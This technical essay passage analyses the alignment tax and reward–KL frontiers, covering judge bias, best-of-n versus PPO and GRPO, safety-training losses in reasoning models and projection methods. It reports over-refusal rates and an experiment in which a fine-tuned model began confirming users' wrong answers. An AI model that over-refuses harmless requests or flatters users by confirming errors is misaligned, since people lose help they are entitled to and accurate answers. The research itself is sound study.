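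**Several judges.** No quantity of prompts corrects a biased judge. On ToxiGen's harmful prompts, the sampling error for Llama-3.1-8B is 0.02 points, and changing the judge moved its rate by a full point. If a judge wrongly flags a share a of safe responses and misses a share b of harmful ones, then

true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a at 1% and b at 10%, an observed rate of 1.12% corresponds to a true rate of 0.13%. Both a and b have to come from human labels, and for very safe models a small error in a can be larger than the true rate.

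Lee and colleagues did this check by comparing all 2,024 possible panels of three judges, drawn from 24 configurations, with human labels on 97 tasks in up to four versions each. The panel they chose gave an average risk score of 37.1%, against 34.7% from the human labels, but on individual responses it was off by 11 points on average. The best panel for the original English prompts did much worse on the Korean versions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge but refused to judge about 23% of the cases. All three judges on the chosen panel come from models that the benchmark also evaluates. It would be safer to leave a model's own judge out when scoring that model, and to publish the frontier for each judge as well as for the majority.

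Distance to an attained frontier depends on which systems are compared. Qwen-2.5-7B would have to refuse 0.63 points fewer harmless prompts on OR-Bench to match Qwen-2.5-32B. Without Qwen-2.5-32B in the audit, the shortfall would be 0.48 points, and the frontier would have three models instead of two. An evaluator should therefore list every system tested, including those with poor results, and give each system's version, the date, the instructions it received and the sampling settings. The list also shows which kinds of systems the frontier represents. The audit includes no closed models, and all of its models are at least a year and a half old, so being on its frontier is weak evidence of how a model compares with the most capable models of late 2026.

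## The theoretical limit on reward for a given departure from the base model

Comparing existing systems can't show how much better a system could be than anything yet built. But this can be calculated for one pair of objectives, high reward and small KL divergence from the base model. A given base model and reward model determine the highest average reward that any method could reach at each divergence. These values form the true Pareto frontier, not just the best trade-offs attained so far, and a system's vertical distance below it is the reward the system is missing. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, derives a formula for this limit and estimates it for two small models.

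### KL divergence as a stand-in for retained ability

Developers want a model to keep the abilities it had before alignment, but they can't test all of them. KL divergence from the original model is easier to measure and can serve as a substitute. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept its abilities. A simple bound supports this. If an ability is scored from 0 to 1 on each response, the average score can change by at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). At 0.02 nats, no ability's average score can fall by more than 0.1.

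The guarantee weakens quickly. At 2 nats the bound is 1, which rules nothing out, and the Apple experiments go up to about 9 nats. At such distances, the effect of divergence on ability has to be measured. A model that opens every answer with a greeting the base model used once in 10,000 answers has moved 9.2 nats without necessarily losing any ability. A small average divergence can also accompany a serious loss. If one prompt in a hundred is about chemistry and the base model refuses a tenth of those, a model that refuses all of them and otherwise behaves as before has an average divergence of only 0.023 nats, but is useless for chemistry. The average also covers only the prompts in the test set, so a small divergence on safety prompts is little evidence about programming.

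Divergence is hard to measure, too. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that estimated divergence did not reflect large differences in response length between models. They warn that training against an estimate may lead a model to exploit the estimate's errors. A system on the reward–KL frontier can therefore still be dominated once someone tests its abilities directly.

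### The best policy for a given reward

Fix one prompt. Let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of response y, r(y) its reward, and λ the strength of the KL penalty (β in the earlier formulas for RLHF). With a single reward, the third section's formula for the best policy, or set of response probabilities, becomes

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, with Z = E₀[exp(r/λ)],

where E₀ is the average over the base model's responses. To prove that π* is best, compare it with any other policy π:

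log(π(y)/π*(y)) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/λ + log Z.

Averaging this over π's own responses, multiplying by λ and rearranging gives

E_π[r] − λD(π‖π₀) = λ log Z − λD(π‖π*).

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) states this identity as a lemma. The left side is the quantity that RLHF maximises. On the right, the first term is the same for every policy, and the last divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy.

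The identity also solves the problem of maximising reward under a fixed KL budget. If π has the same divergence from the base model as π*, then

E*[r] − E_π[r] = λD(π‖π*),

where E* is the average over the responses of π*. No policy with that divergence, or a smaller one, can earn more than π*. The formula also gives the distance to the frontier, since a policy's missing reward is λ times its divergence from the optimal policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, used this relationship in the other direction. They showed that any method whose reward is close to the limit must also have nearly the same response probabilities as π*.

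Lowering λ moves π* along the frontier towards higher reward and higher divergence. With many prompts, using the same λ for all of them gives the highest average reward for a given average divergence, because π* then diverges more on the prompts where divergence gains more reward.

### The size of the gain

Taking logarithms in the definition of π* gives an expression for the reward:

r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z.

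Its average over the responses of π* is λD(π*‖π₀) + λ log Z. Its average over the base model's responses is −λD(π₀‖π*) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second from the first removes Z:

gain = λ [ D(π*‖π₀) + D(π₀‖π*) ].

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. The formula is the main theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, and it holds for any base model and any reward, provided the averages are finite.

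Used directly, the formula is circular, because it requires the optimal policy that one is trying to assess. But π* is only a reweighting of the base model. Give each response the weight v = exp(r/λ)/Z. These weights average 1 over the base model's responses, so for any quantity s that depends on the response,

E*[s] − E₀[s] = E₀[sv] − E₀[s]E₀[v] = Cov₀(s, v).

Setting s = r gives the gain as a covariance under the base model alone. One can also set s to another quantity, such as length or another reward model's score, to calculate how optimising r would change it.

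### An example with two outcomes

Suppose each response earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, the base model succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and exp(1/λ) = 16, so that λ is about 0.361. Then Z = 0.8 + 0.2 × 16 = 4. The optimal policy makes each successful response four times as likely as before and each failure a quarter as likely, which raises the success rate to 0.8. Its divergence from the base model is

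0.8 log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) = 0.832 nats.

The divergence in the other direction happens to be the same, so the Jeffreys divergence is 1.664. Multiplying it by λ gives a gain of 0.600, as expected.

A trained model with the same divergence of 0.832 nats but a success rate of only 0.5 is 0.3 below the frontier in reward at fixed divergence. Reaching 0.5 requires only 0.223 nats, so the model is 0.609 nats from the frontier at fixed reward. That extra divergence comes from changes that made no difference to the reward, for instance in style.

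### The square-root bound

The first section mentioned a conjecture that reward can rise only in proportion to the square root of KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved a bound of this form (the journal version, from 2025, has Apoorva Nitsure as co-author). Suppose the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. Then every policy satisfies

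gain ≤ √(2σ²D(π‖π₀)).

Under this condition, no algorithm can exceed the bound. If the base model's rewards have heavier tails, the bound is higher, and for one common class of tails it includes an extra term proportional to the divergence.

Any reward between 0 and 1 meets the condition with σ² = 1/4, so in the example the bound is √(0.832/2) = 0.645, while the true limit is 0.600. An evaluator who used the bound would overstate every system's distance to the frontier at that divergence by 0.045.

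If the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with variance σ², the optimal policy raises the average reward by σ²/λ at a divergence of σ²/(2λ²), so the gain exactly equals the earlier bound, √(2σ²D). Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore go too far when they call that bound non-achievable and say that their theorem disproves the square-root scaling. In the two-outcome example, the bound is too high because it uses σ² = 1/4, which is large enough for any distribution of rewards between 0 and 1. The smallest valid σ² for a base success rate of 0.2 is about 0.216, and with it the bound at 0.832 nats is 0.600, the same as the limit. The bound is still too high at other divergences. For example, a policy that always succeeds gains 0.8 at 1.609 nats, where the bound is 0.835. Mroueh also reports that such bounds are often tight in practice. The exact formula's advantages are that it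 works for any distribution of rewards and doesn't require knowing σ².

### Estimating the limit from samples

To estimate the frontier, one draws n responses per prompt from the base model and scores them. With rewards rᵢ and eᵢ = exp(rᵢ/λ), the estimators are

gain ≈ Σ rᵢeᵢ / Σ eᵢ − (1/n) Σ rᵢ

KL ≈ Σ rᵢeᵢ / (λ Σ eᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σ eᵢ ).

In the example, ten responses with two successes give an estimated gain of 32/40 − 0.2 = 0.6 and an estimated KL of 0.832, both equal to the true values. About a fifth of the time, ten responses include three successes, and the estimates are then 0.573 and 0.715. The same samples work for every λ, so tracing the whole curve requires no further generation or training.

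Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the true values as n grows. Convergence is slow when λ is small, because a few high-reward responses then dominate the sums. In their tests, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough to estimate the gain. Estimates from 10 or 100 samples understated the achievable reward and truncated the curve.

The curve is cut short because the KL estimated from n samples cannot exceed log n. The estimate measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the samples, and it reaches log n when one sample has all the weight. This limit is 2.3 nats for ten samples and 9.2 for 10,000.

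### Why best-of-n comes close

When rewards are only 0 or 1, best-of-n sampling can reach the frontier exactly. In the example, best-of-7 fails only if all seven responses fail, so its success rate is 1 − 0.8⁷ = 0.790. It makes successful responses more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another, just as π* does when exp(1/λ) is about 15.1. Its divergence is 0.805 nats, and no policy at that divergence has a higher success rate.

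The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-n,

log n − (n − 1)/n,

gives 1.089 nats for n = 7. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound, although many earlier papers had treated it as exact. At 1.089 nats the frontier in the example is at 0.884, so an evaluator who trusted the formula would report a shortfall of nine percentage points that doesn't exist.

The formula is nearly exact when rewards are distinct and every response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n. It can be badly wrong for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", to which the base model gives the same few answers. If there are only two equally likely responses, with different rewards, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Beirami and colleagues proposed a better estimator, which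 uses the base model's probability of the response that best-of-n returned. They conjecture that on average it doesn't fall below the true divergence, and this held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

With other rewards, best-of-n is usually close to the frontier but not on it. Gui and colleagues studied the win rate, which is how often a policy's response beats one from the base model. For continuous rewards, best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of the time, which they found is less than one percentage point below the best possible win rate at the same divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7 per cent of the time and the best possible rate is about 67.6 per cent.

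That result doesn't hold for average reward in general, because a win rate depends only on the order of the responses. Suppose the base model's responses have rewards of 0, 1 or 10 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an average of 1.4. Best-of-2 raises the average to 2.46 at a divergence of 0.137 nats. The optimal policy reaches about 3.20 at the same divergence because it shifts probability to the responses with reward 10, while part of best-of-2's divergence comes from replacing 0s with 1s. Best-of-2 therefore achieves only 59 per cent of the possible gain.

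For average reward, the theory covers special cases. Yang and colleagues proved that best-of-n and π* become equivalent for long responses if the reward adds up over tokens and each token is independent of the others, which isn't true of real language models. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to models in which each token depends on a limited number of preceding ones. They showed that the divergence per token vanishes, but the total divergence between the two policies could still grow with length. They also showed that, for single outputs with distinct rewards, the two policies coincide exactly when the rewards' distances below some maximum follow an exponential distribution. That theorem doesn't cover the example with rewards of 0 and 1, because its rewards tie.

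A variant called soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). As n grows, its output distribution approaches π* for any reward, including the 0, 1 and 10 case. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) bounds its distance from π* for finite n.

### The experiments

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two base models, neither of which had gone through RLHF. Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model of the same size, trained on people's preferences between summaries, scored the results. Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and a reward model built from Zephyr-7B scored the answers for safety. The team drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10 to estimate the frontier.

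They compared it with best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO limits how much each update can change the model, and GRPO scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives each method's largest gain in average reward within the range of the estimated frontier, which ends at 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarisation.

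| Method | Safety, Zephyr-7B | Summarisation, Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, best run | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO, best run | 2.084 | 0.214 |

Best-of-n reached at least 98 per cent of the limit on both tasks. GRPO reached 77 and 73 per cent, and PPO 75 and 55 per cent. These percentages compare maxima that may occur at different divergences, so they don't measure the distance to the frontier exactly. But at every divergence tested, the gain from best-of-n was at or near the limit, while the gains from GRPO and PPO were well below it. The team concluded that current reinforcement learning methods have a structural limitation.

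### How far the conclusion holds

The team made 56 training runs, and PPO's results depended heavily on the settings. Its largest gain per run ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across 13 runs on the safety task, and from 0.011 to 0.214 across 15 runs on summarisation, so a longer search might well find something better. GRPO on the safety task is stronger evidence of a real gap, because all 13 runs gained between 1.886 and 2.117, far below 2.764, though they covered only a narrow range of learning rates. On summarisation, five GRPO runs with the same listed settings gained between 0.249 and 0.277, so small differences between methods mean little.

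Best-of-n uses the reward model on every prompt. A trained model has to store what it learned in its parameters and apply it to new prompts without the reward model. Some of the gap may therefore come from generalisation or limited capacity, and a better optimiser would not close that part.

Pythia-1B and Zephyr-7B are small models from 2023. The most capable models of 2026 are far larger, and their developers train them for much longer with reinforcement learning. Nobody can tell from these two models whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated the Apple experiments.

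The estimator has no information about responses too rare to appear in the base model's samples. If one response in a million succeeds, a set of 10,000 samples contains no success 99 per cent of the time, and the estimated gain is then zero at every λ. But at 9.14 nats, where the published safety curve ends, the true frontier allows a success rate of about 70 per cent.

Best-of-n misses the same responses. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as under the base model, so best-of-10,000 would succeed at most 1 per cent of the time in this case. Reinforcement learning could in principle go further, because each update changes what the model samples next, and rare responses can become common in stages. Monteiro Paes and colleagues shade the region above the estimated curve as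 unachievable, but strictly this holds only if the samples include the responses that matter.

At the high-divergence end, the agreement between best-of-n and the estimated limit also results partly from how the limit is estimated. The safety curve ends at 9.14 nats, just under the ceiling of log 10,000 = 9.21, so almost all the weight there is on the best of the 10,000 samples for each prompt. The estimated limit there is roughly the average reward of best-of-10,000. But the true divergence of best-of-10,000 is at most 8.21 nats, so the estimated curve should lie below the true frontier near its end. The middle of the curve is more reliable, since estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlap there.

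If these errors put the estimated frontier below the true one, PPO and GRPO are even further from the true frontier than they seem, so the finding that they fall short still holds, provided their own divergence was measured well. The finding that best-of-n is close to the best possible is less certain, because the estimate misses the same things that best-of-n misses.

By the usual formula, best-of-n needs about 19 responses per request to reach 2 nats from the base model and about 400 to reach 5, and each further nat multiplies the number by about 2.7. A model trained with PPO or GRPO generates one response per request, so best-of-n no longer dominates the trained models once inference compute counts as an objective.

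The choice among sampling methods also depends on compute. Beirami and colleagues analysed a procedure that generates responses until one passes a reward threshold. If this takes ten attempts on average, the procedure wins 95 per cent of comparisons with the base model, at a divergence of 2.30 nats. Best-of-10 wins 91 per cent at 1.40 nats. Best-of-26 has the same divergence as the threshold method and wins slightly more often, about 96 per cent, but needs 2.6 times as many attempts. They leave open how to get the best trade-offs between compute, reward and divergence.

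Training a model to imitate best-of-n could avoid the need to sample n responses for every prompt. Gui and colleagues found that training on the winning responses alone brought only marginal improvement. Their method also uses the worst response from each set, and the resulting model had much higher win rates than models trained with rival methods, for a similar change in response length. That suggests the gap between training and best-of-n can narrow, although they measured length and win rate instead of KL and reward.

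All of these limits apply to the score from a particular reward model. The Apple team also shows that errors in that score do more damage as λ gets smaller.

### Several rewards

The derivation extends to several objectives if one replaces r with a weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ. Write π_w for the optimal policy under weights w, and define the scaled log partition function Φ(w) = λ log Z(w), where Z(w) = E₀[exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/λ)]. Differentiating with respect to one weight gives

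∂Φ/∂wᵢ = λ × E₀[ (rᵢ/λ) exp(Σ wⱼrⱼ/λ) ] / Z(w) = E_w[rᵢ],

which is the average of rᵢ under π_w. The gradient of Φ is therefore the full list of expected rewards on the frontier. Differentiating again shows how they respond to the weights:

∂E_w[rᵢ]/∂wⱼ = Cov_w(rᵢ, rⱼ)/λ.

Increasing an objective's weight while holding the others fixed never lowers that objective's expected reward, because the rate of change is proportional to the reward's variance, which can't be negative. Whether it raises or lowers another objective's expected reward depends on the sign of the covariance between the two rewards under the current policy.

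Suppose the base model's responses to some prompt are both helpful and harmless 10 per cent of the time, only helpful 40 per cent, only harmless 40 per cent, and neither 10 per cent. The reward for each quality is 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise. With exp(1/λ) = 16 again, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL |
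|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.235 | 0.469 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.842 | 0.421 | 0.302 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.653 | 0.653 | 0.221 |

The base model scores 0.5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so optimising for helpfulness alone cuts harmlessness by more than half. The three policies diverge from the base model by different amounts, so comparing them at a fixed KL budget requires a different λ for each weighting. Because mixtures of policies are allowed here, varying the weights traces the whole frontier (see the third section).

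The identity for a single reward also carries over. For every policy and every choice of weights,

Σ wᵢE_π[rᵢ] ≤ Φ(w) + λD(π‖π₀).

This turns a system's measured scores into a distance. Suppose a trained model scores 0.6 on both objectives at a divergence of 0.221 nats. With equal weights, the right side is 0.573 + 0.080 = 0.653, so the model could gain 0.053 on both objectives without moving further from the base model. In general, the directional distance along (1, 1) at the system's own divergence is the right side minus the system's weighted score, minimized over all λ and all non-negative weights that sum to 1.

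The estimate needs only one set of base-model samples, scored by every reward model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the same property of the log partition function in a proof that interpolates between two rewards, but their experiments cover only single rewards. An estimate for several rewards would also miss rare responses, and this would matter more because responses that do well on every objective are likely to be the rarest.

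In the example, a tenth of the base model's responses score 1 on both objectives. A policy that gives only those responses has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats from the base model, so helpfulness and harmlessness conflict only at smaller KL budgets.

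## Telling a forced trade-off from one that better methods can remove

When safety training makes a model worse at mathematics, part of the loss may be unavoidable for any model that safe, while the rest comes from how developers trained this one. Write a₀ for the model's ability before safety training, a₁ for its ability afterwards, and a* for the highest ability of any feasible system that is at least as safe as the trained model. Then

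a₀ − a₁ = (a₀ − a*) + (a* − a₁).

The first bracket is the forced loss. If it is zero or negative, the extra safety could have been gained without any loss of ability. The second bracket is the trained model's distance to the frontier, measured in ability alone.

Suppose safety training lowers a score from 80 to 60, and another method later reaches the same safety with a score of 75. Then a*, the highest score achievable at that level of safety, is at least 75, so at most 5 of the 20 lost points were forced. Further experiments may lower that limit, but failed attempts alone can't prove that the last 5 points are forced, because a proof must cover every system in the feasible set.

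The first section gave such an argument for why no model can both answer the cybersecurity expert and refuse an intruder who sends the same text. The argument assumes that the model sees only the text and must either answer or refuse. A developer who changes either condition may remove the trade-off. Anyone who calls a trade-off forced should therefore state the conditions they assume and give a reason that applies to every system under them.

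### Losses in reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how safety training affects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They fine-tuned two copies of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from Qwen-32B-instruct, with five passes over 1,000 examples each. One copy was trained on DirectRefusal, in which a short fixed thought precedes each refusal, and the other on SafeChain, which has long chains of thought. They then tested both copies on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level science (GPQA), and used a moderation model to judge their answers to 1,000 harmful questions. The table gives percentages.

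| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Of the four models, those that reason better also give more harmful answers, so none dominates another and the results look like a frontier. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But they tried only two datasets, with one training setting, which is too little to estimate a*.

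In another of their results, the reasoning model LIMO32B fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent on GPQA after training on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The original model did better on both measures, so it dominates the trained one and none of the loss was forced.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from the wording of the training data. Other models or people had written the safe responses, and a model that learns to imitate them also learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning. So before training the model, they asked it to restate each chain of thought and answer in its own words. If a restatement ran too long or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

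They tested the idea on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang's main model. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests, and 38.3 per cent of its responses to harmful requests were safe. The percentages below were measured after training on three datasets, with the original and the restated responses.

| Dataset | Reasoning, original | Reasoning, restated | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, restated |
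|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With R1-ACT, both versions are equally safe by this measure. Training on the original responses lowered the reasoning score by 36.7 points, and training on the restated ones lowered it by 15.5. If the scores are accurate, at least 21.2 points of the original loss were avoidable, so at most 15.5 were forced. The DirectRefusal results need more care because restating the responses also reduced safety. They show that a model can be 96.3 per cent safe while losing only 9.1 points, but not how many points it would have to lose to be 99.5 per cent safe.

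The figures depend heavily on the tests. Both R1-ACT models still gave harmful answers to about 40 per cent of the questions in BeaverTails, a separate safety test. The reasoning tests limited the thoughts and answer together to 5,000 tokens, so some of the apparent loss may come from answers that were cut off. Xie and colleagues also found that ten training examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. This suggests the model could already recognise harmful requests, and that safety training need not change its reasoning much.

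Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used another method, training models by reinforcement learning on safety, reasoning and harmless requests together. Their 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. That small drop in the average hides a larger one on LiveCodeBench, one of the coding tests, from 39.8 to 33.7. The average also leaves out the over-refusal rate, which rose from 4.7 to 22.3 per cent. Without the harmless requests in the training data, that rate reached 47.7 per cent.

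*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, and notes that a slight loss remains even with the methods meant to prevent it. That remaining loss is only an upper limit on the forced loss, because better methods might reduce it further. The claim that the loss is inevitable also conflicts with the early RLHF experiments in the first section, where alignment training made the larger models better on several tests.

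### A narrow skill and general alignment

Training a model for another purpose can also make it less safe. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested seven ways of teaching a model a narrow behaviour without changing how it behaves elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, as a stand-in for behaviour that might be useful in one context and dangerous in others. Ordinary fine-tuning on such data also makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. The methods could use about 300 examples of good behaviour to prevent this.

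Mixing these examples into the training data did not improve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model then learned the medical behaviour less well. The methods that came closest to achieving both aims were direct preference optimisation and a KL penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour on the good examples. Even so, Azarbal and colleagues found a consistent trade-off across the methods.

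The trade-off isn't forced if a developer can run two models. A simple classifier could send medical questions to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the original, and the pair would do well on both objectives as long as the classifier rarely erred. The experiment shows that it is hard to train one network to make that distinction from a few hundred examples. Azarbal and colleagues also report that longer training with the KL penalty improved the trade-off, so their curves had not reached a limit.

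A second experiment trained Gemma-2b-it on problems about greatest common divisors, including conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer and the assistant confirms it. The model became better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, even on problems it could solve. The training data lacked examples of wrong proposals, so the rules "confirm correct answers" and "confirm everything" fit equally well. Routing would not help here, because the model confirms wrong answers on the same kind of problem it was trained on.

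Several methods reduced the problem by using extra examples of the assistant correcting users about capital cities, though the estimates were imprecise even with six repetitions of the training. Only examples about greatest common divisors reliably prevented the problem on questions about that topic. So the trade-off may be forced only for a developer who has no such examples and cannot write any.

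### Changing the permitted answers

OpenAI took a different approach to requests that could serve good or bad purposes. Its earlier models had learned to classify a request and then either comply or refuse. In August 2025 the company described safe-completions, a training method used for GPT-5 that assesses the safety of the response instead of the intent behind the request. The reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a score for staying within the safety rules, so a response has to do well on both to earn a high reward.

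An invented example shows why this can help with the expert and the intruder. Suppose a refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. A model that answers in full with probability h, and otherwise refuses, averages h for helpfulness and 1 − h for safety, so changing h only trades one score for the other. Now suppose the model can also give a general explanation without the operational details, which scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. Answering 60 per cent of requests in full and refusing the rest gives the same average helpfulness but a safety score of only 0.4. The product of the two scores is 0.54 for the explanation and zero for both a refusal and a full answer.

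The model still cannot distinguish the expert from the intruder, but the trade-off between complying and refusing was forced only while those were the only options. Some conflict remains, because the expert may need details that the explanation leaves out.

OpenAI reported that the new training made models both more helpful and safer, especially on requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The company ran the tests itself, including controlled experiments and comparisons between released models. Independent evaluators would need to grade the content of each response, since counting only refusals would miss most of the improvement.

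### Safety and capability as directions

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of how much loss is forced. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, where d is the model's width. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to a direction v in this space and a capability to a direction c, both of length 1. Alignment training shifts the points by some average amount δ, which changes safety and capability by

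ΔS = v · δ and ΔC = c · δ.

The length of δ can't exceed a budget B. This limit stands in for the KL penalty, since the KL divergence from a small shift grows with the square of the shift's length.

To find the frontier, split δ into a part along c, which has length ΔC, and a part at right angles to it, which can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) long. If α is the angle between v and c, safety gains cos α for each unit along c, and at most sin α for each unit at right angles. The largest safety gain for a given change in capability is therefore

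ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Young proves that for every ΔC between −B and B, some shift reaches this value. The squared tax rate, τ = cos²α, is the squared length of v's projection onto c. With several capabilities, τ is the squared length of v's projection onto the space they span. In the table, B = 1.

| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change at full safety gain | Safety gain with capability fixed | Squared tax rate τ |
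|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.866 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

When the safety and capability directions are 120 degrees apart, a one-unit step straight along the safety direction lowers capability by 0.5. A step of the same length can still raise safety by 0.866 without lowering capability, so a loss is forced only if the developer demands a larger safety gain. A step halfway between the two directions improves both objectives by 0.5. At 60 degrees, a step straight along the safety direction also raises capability by 0.5, so no loss is forced.

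The squared tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Squaring removes the sign, so the rate doesn't show whether improving safety lowers or raises capability. It does determine the safety gain when capability must stay exactly the same, which is B√(1 − τ). But few developers would object to an increase in capability. At 60 degrees, holding capability fixed gives up 0.134 of safety and 0.5 of capability for no benefit.

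The same problem undermines Young's account of the zero-angle case. At zero degrees the frontier equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so each unit of safety gained brings a unit of capability. The paper instead describes this as the hardest case, in which any safety gain loses nearly as much capability. That one-to-one loss occurs at 180 degrees, where ΔS = −ΔC. The revised version of 3 March 2026 still contains the mistake. Young also suggests that a dangerous capability may point the same way as safety, so that removing the danger means removing the capability. That would be a real conflict, but removing the capability means moving against its direction, and the paper defines a safety gain as movement along v.

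### Methods that separate the two directions

Several training methods use similar geometry. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) allows a change Δ to a weight matrix W only if ΔK = 0, where K contains internal representations of general-purpose text. Then (W + Δ)K = WK, so the matrix's outputs for those representations don't change. According to Young, the method reduced scores by less than 1 per cent on most capability tests, but by more in mathematics and coding.

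SAVeR² uses a one-sided rule. If the safety step s and the reasoning step r point in conflicting directions, so that s · r is negative, the method replaces s by

s − (s · r / r · r) r.

Otherwise it leaves s unchanged. At 120 degrees this gives the 0.866 in the table, and at 60 degrees it keeps the whole safety gain. However, when Sun and colleagues removed the mechanism that protects reasoning, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 1.2 on LiveCodeBench. Much of the model's retained ability must come from other parts of the training, such as the reasoning problems mixed into the data.

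*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces OGPSA, a method that removes any part of the safety gradient that lies in the space spanned by a few capability gradients, whether that part would help or harm capabilities. In a two-stage training procedure, OGPSA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average gain across safety and general tests from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent. Sun, Zhang and colleagues stress that interference between gradients is only one cause of the alignment tax, alongside poor data, badly specified objectives, badly adjusted refusals and optimiser settings.

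A more sophisticated geometric method doesn't guarantee a better model. In experiments by Azarbal and colleagues, simple gradient projection gave the best result on the greatest-common-divisor task, while two methods that restrict low-rank weight updates did poorly.

Young makes a further claim about two safety objectives, namely that holding a capability fixed can improve the trade-off between them. Let ρ be the dot product of the two safety directions, and a and b their dot products with the capability direction. Once capability is fixed, the angle θ between what remains of the two safety directions satisfies

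cos θ = (ρ − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

A constraint can only remove options, so it can't move the frontier outwards. At most, it could keep an imperfect training method from making a poor choice. For ρ = 0, a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the best equal gain in the original units is 0.707 with or without the constraint, even though the constraint shrinks the angle from 90 to about 71 degrees. The two objectives seem to conflict less because the paper measures each gain as a fraction of the largest gain still possible under the constraint, and the constraint lowers that maximum.

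### Overlap that shrinks with width

Young's most useful prediction concerns larger models. Some overlap between safety and a capability may be intrinsic, meaning that it comes from the tasks themselves. For instance, persuasion and manipulation both require a model of what the reader believes. Other overlap may be incidental: a network that packs many features into limited space can't place them all at right angles. If incidental directions are random, then on average

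τ ≈ τ₀ + m/d,

where τ₀ is the intrinsic part, m is the number of capabilities with incidental overlap and d is the width.

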